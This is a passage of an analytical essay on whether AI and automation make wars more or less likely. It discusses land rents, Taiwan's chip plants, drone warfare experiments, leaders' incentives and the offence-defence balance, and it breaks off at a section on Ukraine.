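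Suppose labour earns a fixed 60 per cent of a country's income, capital 30 per cent and land 10 per cent, and 100 units of each produce an output of 100. AI systems and robots then become able to do any job as well as a person, and the country adds 9,900 machine workers to its 100 human ones. It also increases its capital a hundredfold, but it has no more land. Output rises to about 6,310. Human workers are now 1 per cent of the workforce, so their combined pay falls from 60 to about 38, while income from land rises from 10 to 631.

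This formula assumes that land's share stays at 10 per cent however much the other inputs grow. Whether it would is an important question, so the table adds two cases in which the share can change. Both combine labour and capital into a single input, X, which grows from 100 to 10,000. If X can easily replace land, output is (0.9√X + 0.1√W)². If it can hardly replace land, output is 1 ÷ (0.9/X + 0.1/W).

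| Case | Output | Pay of human workers | Income from land | Land's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 10 | 10% |
| AI, land easy to replace | 8,281 | 55 | 91 | 1% |
| AI, standard formula | 6,310 | 38 | 631 | 10% |
| AI, land hard to replace | 917 | 0.5 | 842 | 92% |

Land earns more than before in all three cases, and more than human workers do. But if the cost of a war grows with the size of the economies involved, land's share of the economy matters more than the amount it earns, because the share compares the value of a province with what a war would put at risk. When land is easy to replace, its share falls to about a tenth of what it was, as expected from the argument from abundance, but land provides most of the country's income when it is hard to replace.

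The example leaves technology unchanged, but better technology would raise every income in the table. Epoch AI expects this to keep wages up for years, perhaps long after AGI arrives. It estimates about a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years.

Economists also disagree about who would get the share of income that workers lose. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that with AGI, labour's share of income would fall towards zero and almost everything would go to the owners of computing power. Average wages would still be higher than before AGI, but they would stop growing with the economy. His model has no fixed stock of land and lets computing power grow without limit.

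Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives a counterexample in which labour's share of income could instead rise towards 100 per cent. This happens if people have so much of everything machines make that they spend nearly all their extra money on things done by humans. A conqueror would gain very little by seizing such an economy.

Song adds that a fixed stock of chips can lose nearly all its scarcity value if better software gets far more work out of each one. Chips keep earning high returns only while a shortage of them holds back production. Chip plants and data centres may therefore be extremely valuable for some years and much less so later, whereas a good site for a port tends to keep its value.

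Markowitz and colleagues found a link between land rents and a desire for territory, which would be more worrying if more income came to depend on land and resources. AI could move some rich countries towards living from such rents, though income from computing is more like income from manufacturing than rent from an oilfield. Even then, under the bargaining model, a valuable province would not be enough to cause a war.

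### What an occupier would need from the population

Germany relied on French workers when it exploited occupied France, and Brooks's case against conquering rich countries also depends largely on their workers' skills. AI could reduce this dependence. An occupier could bring its own AI systems, or copy those it found, and run the mines and factories with few local workers.

The standard formula shows how much bargaining power the population would lose. Before AI, a general strike reduces output to zero. With 9,900 machine workers still running, a strike by all 100 human workers reduces it by only 0.6 per cent. An occupier would have less reason to treat people well to keep them working, and might even see them as a burden and drive them out. This version of the argument, the most frightening one, requires AI and robots that can do practically every job, including repairs.

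Until then, an occupier would still face obstacles, because automated production depends on a few vulnerable places. Before an invader arrives, a few engineers could erase control software, destroy transformers or ruin machines that take years to replace. An attacker might doubt that the owner would destroy its own property, but governments at war have often wrecked their own bridges and oil wells.

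Many plants also need parts, chemicals and software updates from abroad, which foreign suppliers could withhold from an occupier. Factory staff know things about their equipment that they have never written down, which makes a plant harder to run without them. That knowledge would offer less protection as AI became able to work it out. An occupier that could make everything at home would also have less to fear from foreign suppliers. Sabotage would remain a danger to the occupier at any level of technology.

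### Taiwan's chip plants

Taiwan's chip industry is the clearest current example of an industry that AI has made more valuable and that a rival might capture. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms design, including Nvidia's AI processors. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, put Taiwan's share of world capacity for advanced processor chips at 69 per cent in 2022. The usual estimate for the newest of these chips is about 90 per cent.

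China's government has claimed Taiwan since 1949, decades before the chipmaker TSMC existed, so chips did not create the dispute. They might still affect whether China attacks. Many Taiwanese speak of a "silicon shield", the idea that the United States would defend Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and that China would hold back because its own factories need them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its yearly output, with lost chips accounting for much of that.

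Taiwan's chip industry helps deter a Chinese attack because both China and the United States depend on it. If automated labour becomes the main source of a country's economic strength, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests it could, the United States has more reason to protect the plants that supply its AI companies. But the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. China therefore has less to lose than before if production stops, while the United States has more.

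China would be very unlikely to capture the plants in working order. They need steady electricity, and Taiwan imports more than nine-tenths of its energy. They also need extremely pure water, Japanese chemicals and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, whose engineers help maintain them. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced machines remotely.

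TSMC's chip factories in Taiwan are fairly sturdy. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, the company had more than 70 per cent of its equipment running again within ten hours. But it recovered that quickly because its staff were there and its suppliers were still delivering, and neither would be likely after an invasion.

Taiwan's chip plants could add to China's reasons for invading even though they are fragile. Suppose working plants would be worth 100 to China, and it has a 5 per cent chance of getting them running. They then add 5 to the value of taking Taiwan. If Beijing also puts a value of 30 on depriving the United States of the chips, the plants add 35, and 30 of that would remain even if they were in ruins. Plans to sabotage the plants can remove the motive to capture the industry, but not a wish to slow down a rival's AI, which sabotage may even help to fulfil.

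New plants elsewhere are slowly reducing Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in March 2025 it raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. The Semiconductor Industry Association forecast in 2024 that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity would fall to 47 per cent by 2032, while the American share would grow from almost nothing to 28 per cent. The newest generation of chips still goes into production in Taiwan first.

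As the United States makes more of its own chips, it has less to lose if Taiwan falls, which may make it less willing to fight, and wrecking Taiwan's plants would do less damage to American AI. A Chinese government that mainly wants the island, and hopes the United States will stay out, therefore has a reason to wait until the new American plants open, while one that mainly wants to hurt American AI has a reason to act before then. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the contest over chips, and its leaders talk about the claim far more than about chips, so the island is probably their main goal.

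### Minerals and electricity

Competition for the materials and energy that AI uses has increased, but so far governments have mostly competed through trade rules and contracts. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began to require export licences for several of them. It announced much wider controls in October and suspended those a month later as part of a trade truce. These controls gave other countries a strong reason to open their own mines and refineries, which cost far less than a war would.

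The United States signed an agreement with Ukraine in April 2025 for a share in future mining projects there. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more deals of this kind. They think leading countries or companies might buy up mineral rights and good sites for power plants before others realise how valuable they are. Such purchases could cause resentment and future disputes even if they are made peacefully.

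Examples of fighting over minerals are easier to find in weak states. In 2024 the M23 rebels, who United Nations experts say have Rwanda's backing, captured the mines around Rubaya in eastern Congo. These mines produce a large share of the world's coltan, the ore of a metal used in electronic components. The experts estimated that the rebels were collecting about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade. The conflict has much older ethnic and political roots, but the mines help pay for it. The mines also fit Brooks's exception for minerals.

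Electricity is a different kind of constraint because most countries can add to their supply by building solar farms, gas plants or reactors. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and that their consumption would roughly double by 2030. Competition for power among data centres can be fierce within a region, but invading a neighbour to get electricity would be slower and much more dangerous than building power stations at home.

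Growth could eventually open up new territory to compete for. Asteroids and other planets contain far more of some scarce materials than people can reach on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first country to exploit them could dominate the others without attacking anyone. They compare this to Russia, which multiplied its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from that land. Rivals that expected such a lead might use force to prevent it.

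### What growth does not shrink

Many of the places that states fight over already have little economic value. Thailand and Cambodia would both still want the temples on their border if each were ten times as rich. Greater wealth could even make disputes over such places more expensive to settle, because a government that would spend 1 per cent of national income to keep a holy site could spend ten times as much once income had grown tenfold. Similarly, in Song's model, people who have enough machine-made goods use the money they save to bid for land.

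Land that protects a country from attack also keeps its value. The Golan Heights overlook northern Israel however rich Israel and Syria become, and if both grow equally fast and buy better weapons, neither is safer. Drexler believes good defences could stop one country's wealth from threatening another, but he leaves that argument for elsewhere. He also accepts that a desire for power over other people would remain a problem. Status is similar, because one state can rise in rank only if another falls.

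A ruler may care most about staying in office. Faster national growth can't compensate a leader who expects prison or death after losing power. AI could make control of a government more valuable, because whoever controls the state could tax or seize the mines and data centres without needing most of the population. Foreign powers would then have more to gain by putting a friendly ruler in charge, even if they didn't want to move the border.

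*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), an article about military automation, raises the possibility that political actors will fight over different things as the economy changes. Even before AI, economic motives did not fully explain why states went to war. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it already had more land than any other country and some of the world's largest reserves of oil and gas.

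## Cheaper wars and the political risk to leaders

A state that fights with machines may lose fewer soldiers and spend less money. In the bargaining model, these smaller losses narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Some governments are openly pursuing such machines. The Russian military wants drones and robots that replace soldiers instead of supporting them, partly to reduce its losses, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*.

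A leader who orders a war seldom fights in it and bears only a tiny part of the burden. Machines could therefore greatly reduce the burden on a country without changing its leader's calculation much. They could also remove the one consequence that worries the leader, perhaps public anger over dead soldiers, while the country still suffers heavily in other ways.

### What machines make cheaper

Savings on the purchase price of weapons are the easiest to measure. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, gives a price of $17 million for a crewed American MC-12 reconnaissance plane and just over $4 million for a Predator drone that does similar work. The true saving is smaller, because drones also need operators, mechanics and bases.

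A rival can buy cheap machines too. Iran's Shahed attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs several million. In the model, a state's cost of war includes the damage its enemy does to it. If both sides can destroy more for less money, war may become cheaper to start even though its total cost, including that damage, is no lower.

Machines could replace the most soldiers during an occupation. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, suggested in 1995 that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, Iraq, with about 25 million people in 2003, needed 500,000, roughly three times what the American-led coalition sent. Iran, with about 90 million, would need 1.8 million. If cameras, drones and software let one soldier do the work of five, Iran would require 360,000, which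 a large army could at least consider sending.

It is doubtful that surveillance can replace people on that scale. Few governments have watched a region as closely as China has watched Xinjiang, with cameras, checkpoints and databases. Yet the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 police and security jobs advertised there in the year after August 2016, as the system expanded. Software can pick out a suspect, but people still have to make the arrest, because no robot can yet do so reliably in a hostile city.

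### Whether drones make the public more willing to fight

If voters dislike wars mainly because soldiers die, they should be more willing to support a war fought by machines. Walsh and Schulzke tested this on Americans in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). Each participant read a mock news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. The researchers randomly varied whether the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, then asked participants how strongly they supported it. They ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and again on 1,202 people recruited online.

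People slightly preferred drones to paratroopers. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest level of support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers. If 40 per cent of people would definitely support an attack with drones, about 32 per cent would definitely support one with paratroopers. The gap was a little larger in the online sample. Participants expected more American deaths with paratroopers, but no difference in the chance of success or the danger to civilians, so concern for soldiers probably explains the preference.

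Drones had no clear advantage over crewed aircraft in either sample. In the story about crewed aircraft, the militants probably could not hit them, and Americans are used to wars in which their pilots come home. A drone should therefore gain more support than a crewed plane only against an enemy with good air defences. But the drones of the time were easier to shoot down than fighter jets, so leaders were least likely to choose them against such an enemy. Uncrewed aircraft that could survive against a strong enemy would change this, but the experiment provides little evidence about how voters would react to them.

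Even the modest effect may be overestimated. McDonald and Walsh (2020) point out in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* that leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict. Someone who reads that the government plans to use drones may therefore assume the operation is smaller or safer, and support it more for that reason rather than because of the drones themselves.

These experiments also measure support before the fighting starts. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq were popular at first, and the political scientist John Mueller found that support fell as casualties rose. A war that killed few of a country's own soldiers might keep its support for longer, so replacing soldiers with machines could have more effect on how long wars last than on whether they start. Other scholars argue that voters care more about whether a war is succeeding than about casualties. Support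 for the American intervention in Somalia, for instance, was falling before the 1993 battle that killed eighteen American soldiers.

Walsh and Schulzke also discuss the idea that wars with few casualties lead the public to expect few in the next one. A public used to losing only machines might tolerate fewer deaths than before. If so, its leaders would use drones more readily but hesitate longer before a war that needed infantry.

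Experiments on AI weapons are more recent, and there are fewer of them. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on whether Russians supported a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments influenced them more. The dissertation also models mathematically how two major powers confront each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefit, although none of these effects is certain.

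Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran another recent experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, reported in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* They told some participants about the risk that autonomous weapons would misidentify their targets, and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk affected opinion similarly in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was highest in China. But people may approve of a weapon without wanting a war, and only the Russian experiment measured support for the war itself.

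### When the enemy shoots down a machine

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg suspected that governments generally feel less need to retaliate when they have lost only a machine.

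To test the idea, he recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams, each playing the staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

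| Aircraft lost | Teams | Teams that recommended military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 4 | 0 |
| Plane with a crew of four | 3 | 3 |

The teams that lost a drone suggested diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. The teams that lost a crewed aircraft talked about the dead crew and the need to deter further attacks, and two of the three also wanted to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

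Seven teams is a very small sample, but all three that lost a crew recommended strikes and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were always going to recommend strikes, the chance that these would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They also favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

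All the players were American, and they were advising a superpower that can easily replace a Predator. A country with ten drones might react differently to losing one. The drone was also unarmed and hurt nobody. A government whose citizens die in a drone attack has the same reason to retaliate as it would if a pilot had dropped the bomb.

The drawback of the milder reaction is that it makes drones safer to send and to shoot at. NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonia's in September 2025, NATO aircraft only intercepted them, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025). Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make leaders willing to use force in more situations, but that the resulting clashes are less likely to escalate. He calls the first effect a moral hazard, meaning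 that people take more risks when they expect to bear fewer of the consequences.

The total amount of violence depends on how often clashes happen and how often they become wars. Suppose drones make clashes five times as common but each clash is only a tenth as likely to become a war. The number of wars then falls by half. If each clash is instead a third as likely to become a war, the number rises by two-thirds. Amer Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, complains that it never makes this calculation. The book does report that officers were five times as likely to shoot down an Iranian drone as an equally threatening piloted jet, which is one measure of the effect on clashes. Its main case studies stop in May 2022, before Russia began using large numbers of Shahed drones against Ukrainian cities.

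### Who pays and who decides

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who have to approve a war will hesitate, because they must fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. He thought a monarch who treats the state as his property can go to war for trivial reasons, because he gives up none of his banquets or hunts.

Modern experiments support the part about citizens. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2011 that Americans were less willing to back a war if it would require conscription. Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps found in 2017 that support for a war was lower if the government would pay for it with a new tax instead of borrowing. An army of machines needs no conscripts, and if it is also cheap it needs no special tax, so voters would have neither a draft nor a tax to remind them what the war involves.

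Lower risk to soldiers may also let a leader avoid asking the legislature for approval. American law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. When the bombing of Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that the campaign did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced so little risk of casualties. Many members of Congress objected, but the bombing continued. Walsh and Schulzke found only a small effect on public opinion, but the more important change may be that a leader needs less public support for a war in which no soldiers die.

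In 2007, the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli worked out when a difference between a leader's interests and the country's is enough to cause a war. They call a leader biased if he receives a larger share of the gains from war than of its losses. Two unbiased leaders who can make binding promises will always find a payment that avoids war. If at least one leader is biased enough, there may be no such payment, even when both know all the facts.

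A simplified example uses the same numbers as Fearon's base case. Two countries each hold half of a stake worth 100, and the winner of a war would take the other half. Each country has an even chance of winning and would lose 20 from the fighting whatever the outcome. It can therefore expect to gain 25 and lose 45 (25 from the stake and 20 from the fighting), which leaves it 20 worse off. Suppose a leader enjoys the full value of anything he wins but feels only half of what the country loses. He can expect to gain 25 and lose 22.5, so he prefers war to the present division. If both leaders are like this, no division will satisfy them, because any land or money that one receives makes peace even worse for the other.

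| Share of the country's losses the leader feels | Value of war to the leader if it costs the country 20 | Value of war to the leader if it costs the country 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −20 | −5 |
| 80% | −11 | +1 |
| 50% | +2.5 | +10 |

Reducing the losses from war can make a biased leader prefer war to peace. If fighting would bring losses of 20, a leader who feels 80 per cent of his country's losses still prefers peace, but if it would bring losses of 5, he prefers war. When leaders are unbiased, smaller losses only narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, but they can eliminate it when each side has a mildly biased leader.

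The risk of war depends on which losses the leader escapes. Suppose he ignores most of the cost of fighting but cares as much as anyone about losing land. His cost might then be 4 instead of 20, and the range of acceptable deals would shrink to between 46 and 54 per cent but not disappear. Machines that save soldiers' lives mostly reduce the cost of fighting. A leader is more dangerous if he profits from victory and can shift the consequences of defeat onto others.

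Citizens may prefer a biased leader. Jackson and Morelli show that a country can gain from a leader who is somewhat too eager to fight, because a frightened rival will offer more to keep the peace.

### Rulers who do not need soldiers or taxpayers

Soldiers can refuse to fight. In autumn 1918, German sailors would not put to sea for a last battle against the British, and their mutiny at Kiel grew into the revolution that removed the Kaiser. A ruler with a robot army would not face that danger. If machines also produced most of the country's income, he would depend less on taxpayers, who can demand a say in how he spends their money. The revolutionary leaders with oil money whom Colgan studied, such as Gaddafi, are a partial precedent.

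Autocrats who fear a coup often weaken their own armies by promoting loyal officers over able ones and setting up rival forces to watch each other. A robot army that obeyed only the ruler would remove the need for this and leave him with a stronger force to use abroad. He would still depend on the people who maintain the machines and control their software, and one of them might turn the army against him.

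On the other hand, a ruler who feels safe at home has less reason to start a war. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that the way leaders lose office matters most. Most rulers removed by force end up in exile, in prison or dead, while a prime minister who loses an election usually goes home. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders who feared removal by force were more likely to start conflicts, and those who expected to leave by the ordinary rules were less likely to. A leader who already expects to be overthrown has little more to lose from defeat, and a war may let him win new support or send disloyal officers to the front.

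Robot armies could therefore make autocrats either more or less likely to go to war. They would make coups and mutinies rarer, which removes the motive for war that Chiozza and Goemans identified, but they would also remove the people who could stop a ruler who wants war for other reasons. Which effect is larger probably depends on why the ruler would fight. A dictator who mainly wants to survive might become more peaceful, but one who wants more territory would face fewer obstacles.

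### Unemployment and wars of distraction

A *diversionary war* is one that a leader starts to distract people from trouble at home. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), by the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, examines this as one of six pathways, in which AI causes economic and social upheaval and leaders try to deflect public anger onto a foreign enemy.

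People often rally behind a leader at the start of a conflict, but the benefit may not last. George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89 per cent after the 1991 Gulf War, but he lost the presidential election the next year, largely because of the economy.

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands is the usual example of a diversionary war. Its military government faced a deep recession, and there were large protests in Buenos Aires three days before the landing in April 1982. But the navy had begun planning the operation months earlier, and Argentina had claimed the islands since the nineteenth century. Unrest may have affected the timing more than the goal. The general who led the government lost power within days of the defeat.

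Broader studies give the idea only weak support. In 2003 Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders became less likely to start an international crisis as their risk of losing office rose. Their later work suggests that this average is misleading because many of those leaders faced nothing worse than retirement. Mass unemployment should therefore be more likely to lead to war where it could cause a revolution than where it would cause a change of government. Even where revolution is possible, a ruler may need the army to control the streets rather than fight abroad.

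The Great Depression is the closest historical test of whether mass unemployment leads to war. In the early 1930s about a quarter of American workers had no job, and Congress responded to the decade's foreign crises with laws meant to keep the country out of war. Unemployment was higher in Germany, and Hitler came to power partly as a result. But Germany had almost no unemployment by the time he invaded Poland in 1939, so he did not need a war to distract people without work. Mass unemployment helped to cause that war by changing who governed. AI could also help to cause a war by bringing aggressive leaders to power, but the war might come years later and for different reasons.

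If AI caused unemployment, the economy could still be growing fast, unlike in the Depression of the 1930s, when output fell sharply. The government would then have money to support people who lost their jobs, if it chose to tax the owners of the machines that replaced them. It would also gain little by employing them as soldiers or arms workers if robots did those jobs too.

The four RAND researchers give more general reasons why none of their pathways is likely to cause a major war directly. They argue that leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, that nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and that institutions and human oversight add further safeguards. These are good reasons to doubt that cheap drones or unemployment would lead to a war between the United States and China. They apply less well when a strong state attacks a weaker one that has neither nuclear weapons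 nor a nuclear-armed protector. In such cases, the attacker's own losses are one of the main restraints on it, and machines reduce those losses.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was an attack of this kind, and among the first large tests of AI in an air campaign. The American military hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to figures from its regional command cited in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The military used the Maven Smart System, software that combines video, radar, intercepted signals and older records to help staff find and choose targets, though people still approved the strikes. Pakistan Monthly Review (2026) quotes Brad Cooper, the American commander, as saying that AI let his forces sift huge amounts of data in seconds.

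Speed made their job harder. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay by John Arquilla, puts the average in the first weeks at about 500 targets a day, which would leave just under three minutes for each if the military considered them one at a time. Some strikes must have had far more thought, because several teams can work at once and staff choose many targets before a war starts. But Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under pressure to produce targets more quickly.

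On the first day, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Arquilla attributes the strike to data from before the school opened a decade earlier, which nobody checked against recent satellite images. Old data can also mislead planners who don't use AI, but AI contributed by helping the military strike so many places that checking each one became difficult. Over the following weeks, air strikes hit nearly two dozen more schools and ten hospitals.

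Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of defence, boasted of the precision and effectiveness of the campaign against Iran. Air Force generals and Pentagon officials told Arquilla that they hoped AI would finally let bombing win wars by itself. He argues that it did not, because the attacks failed to force Iran's government to submit. He compares the campaign with earlier ones in which air power did not achieve victory alone, such as the Korean War, where American bombers flattened North Korean cities and the war still ended in a draw. Arquilla has long criticised attempts to win wars by bombing alone, but one of his examples is a partial exception. The bombing of Serbia in 1999 did help to persuade its government to withdraw from Kosovo, although it did little damage to Serbian troops there.

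The war shows why a lower cost per strike can mislead. AI helped the United States find and hit targets faster, but the war was over how Iran's government behaved, and destroying thousands of targets did not settle that. Taking control of the country would have required ground troops, and AI had done little to reduce the number needed.

Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026) describes how Iran also struck neighbouring countries in the Persian Gulf, including AI infrastructure there, and threatened the offices and staff of American AI companies. The war's effects on energy supplies and the wider economy also threatened the AI industry's growth. An attacker that keeps its pilots fairly safe can still expose its allies, companies and economy to retaliation.

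The case does not show whether AI made the attack more likely. The United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 with crewed B-2 bombers, and the two countries had been enemies since 1979. The generals' hopes for AI are suggestive, but they matter here only if they changed the president's decision, and the number of targets hit can't establish that. Better evidence would be records of what his advisers told him about likely losses and the chance of success, and evidence of whether he would have attacked if the forecast had been worse. Crises in which leaders had the same weapons and decided not to use them would also be informative, but these attract much less attention than wars.

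## Whether AI favours attack or defence on the battlefield

How much an attacker stands to lose depends partly on how hard it is to take ground from a defending army. Political scientists call this the *offence-defence balance*. The theory owes most to Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma is that a state which arms to protect itself often makes its neighbours less safe. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because each state then has more to fear from the others and more reason to strike first. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) similarly argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

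Wars should therefore become rarer if AI created a *defence advantage*, meaning that technology helps every defender more than it helps attackers. The bargaining model gives the same result. In the table, two equally strong states again dispute a stake worth 100, but their chances of winning now depend on who attacks.

| Attacker's chance of winning | Peaceful splits if war costs each side 20 | Peaceful splits if war costs each side 5 |
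|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40–60% | none |
| 50% | 30–70% | 45–55% |
| 40% | 20–80% | 35–65% |

Even when war would do little harm to either side, there are many splits that neither would want to overturn if attackers usually lose. If attackers usually win, there are no such splits, as with the two gunslingers. A defence advantage could therefore offset some of the danger that states will be more willing to fight when war does them less harm.

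### Problems with the theory

The balance between attack and defence is hard to measure. It is commonly defined as the ratio of the attacker's spending to the defender's that the attacker needs to win, so if it takes $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that this assumes the ratio is the same for small and large armies, which it may not be. The ratio also can't be observed directly. A quick victory may mean that attacking was easy, or only that the loser had bad generals.

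Most weapons can also be used for both attack and defence. A tank can lead an invasion or drive one back, and an anti-aircraft missile can protect a city or an advancing column. Counting the weapons that AI improves is therefore a poor way to judge whether it will favour attack or defence.

Leaders can be wrong about the balance between attack and defence, as they were in 1914. Machine guns and barbed wire had made attacks across open ground extremely deadly for the attacker, but European armies planned for a short war of attack. Germany meant to beat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. French doctrine called for all-out attack, and about 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914 alone. The western front hardly moved for most of the next four years. If war depended only on the true balance, 1914 should have been a fairly safe year, but governments acted on what they believed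 the balance to be.

Researchers also disagree about whether easy conquest is the worst case. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because small armies are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst in the middle of the range, where they need large armies to deter each other and any war would be large. When attacking is very easy, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. If the model is right, a technology that moved the world only part of the way towards defence could leave states worse off, even if it made war less frequent.

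### More weapons on both sides

AI and robotics could greatly increase the number of weapons that armies have. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that if both sides' forces grow equally, the growth can favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

In one model of an invasion, the defender must guard ten points along a border. It doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few points. The model assumes that at most 10,000 troops can usefully fight at one point and that each defender cancels out two attackers.

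| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When armies are small, the defender's line is thin and an attacker can overwhelm it at one place. As both armies grow, more such breakthroughs are possible at first, but eventually the defender has so many troops everywhere that the attacker can't fit enough into any one place to outnumber them two to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France had not reached this point in 1940. It had built the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications, along its border with Germany but not along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the Germans went round it. If both sides had had twice as much money to spend, France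 might have held.

Who benefits when both sides add weapons depends on whether the defender can fill every gap. A warship under missile attack probably can't, because it can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If it fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, on average two missiles will get through out of ten, and 20 out of a hundred, so adding weapons to both sides only helps the attacker. Drones may be different, since they can hover and attack several targets in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender.

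Their invasion model also assumes that the attacker has surprise. If drones and satellites show where 10,000 troops are gathering, the defender can move troops there, and even a small army may stop the attack. Better surveillance could therefore help defenders well before they have enough forces to cover the whole border, although it would also help attackers find the gaps.

### Crossing open ground

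In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders on land once more than one state has the technology. He sees no reason why more accurate weapons should do more to help attackers keep defenders under cover than to help defenders hit the troops advancing across open ground. He adds that AI could give defenders much smarter, remotely controlled mines.

Small improvements in accuracy add up quickly over a long crossing. In the table, a vehicle faces ten separate chances of being hit and destroyed.

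| Chance of a hit each time | Crossings the vehicle survives | Vehicles needed for three to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 9 |
| 20% | 11% | 28 |

Attackers can respond by making fewer or shorter crossings. If speed, smoke or darkness reduces the defender's ten chances to destroy a vehicle to two, the vehicle survives 64 per cent of crossings even when each attempt has a 20 per cent probability of success.

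The drones' chances of a hit are also unlikely to be independent, because fog or jamming affects all of a defender's drones at once. Suppose the drones are useless on half of all days, and on the other days each has a 40 per cent chance of a hit. The average is still 20 per cent, but the vehicle survives about half of its crossings instead of 11 per cent, nearly all of them on days when the drones don't work. An attacker that can choose which day to cross will do even better.

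Defenders have to move too, because they need food, ammunition and fresh troops. If an attacker can hit the roads behind the front, the defenders' trucks are as likely to be hit as the attacker's tanks. The argument that AI favours defence is therefore strongest for troops who can stay hidden and have plenty of supplies.

Fearon's main exception is a state that gets the new technology first. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the western Pacific. Chinese troops would have to cross about 130 kilometres of sea, which should favour the defence. But American ships and aircraft would also have to cross open water to help, and their bases are in known places. Fearon thinks the United States could protect its forces with submarines, mobile launchers and bombers that are hard to find, if it had time to prepare. He also expects that turning ideas from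 AI into working weapons will depend on factories and training, so the country that reorganises its arms industry fastest may benefit most.

### Ukraine

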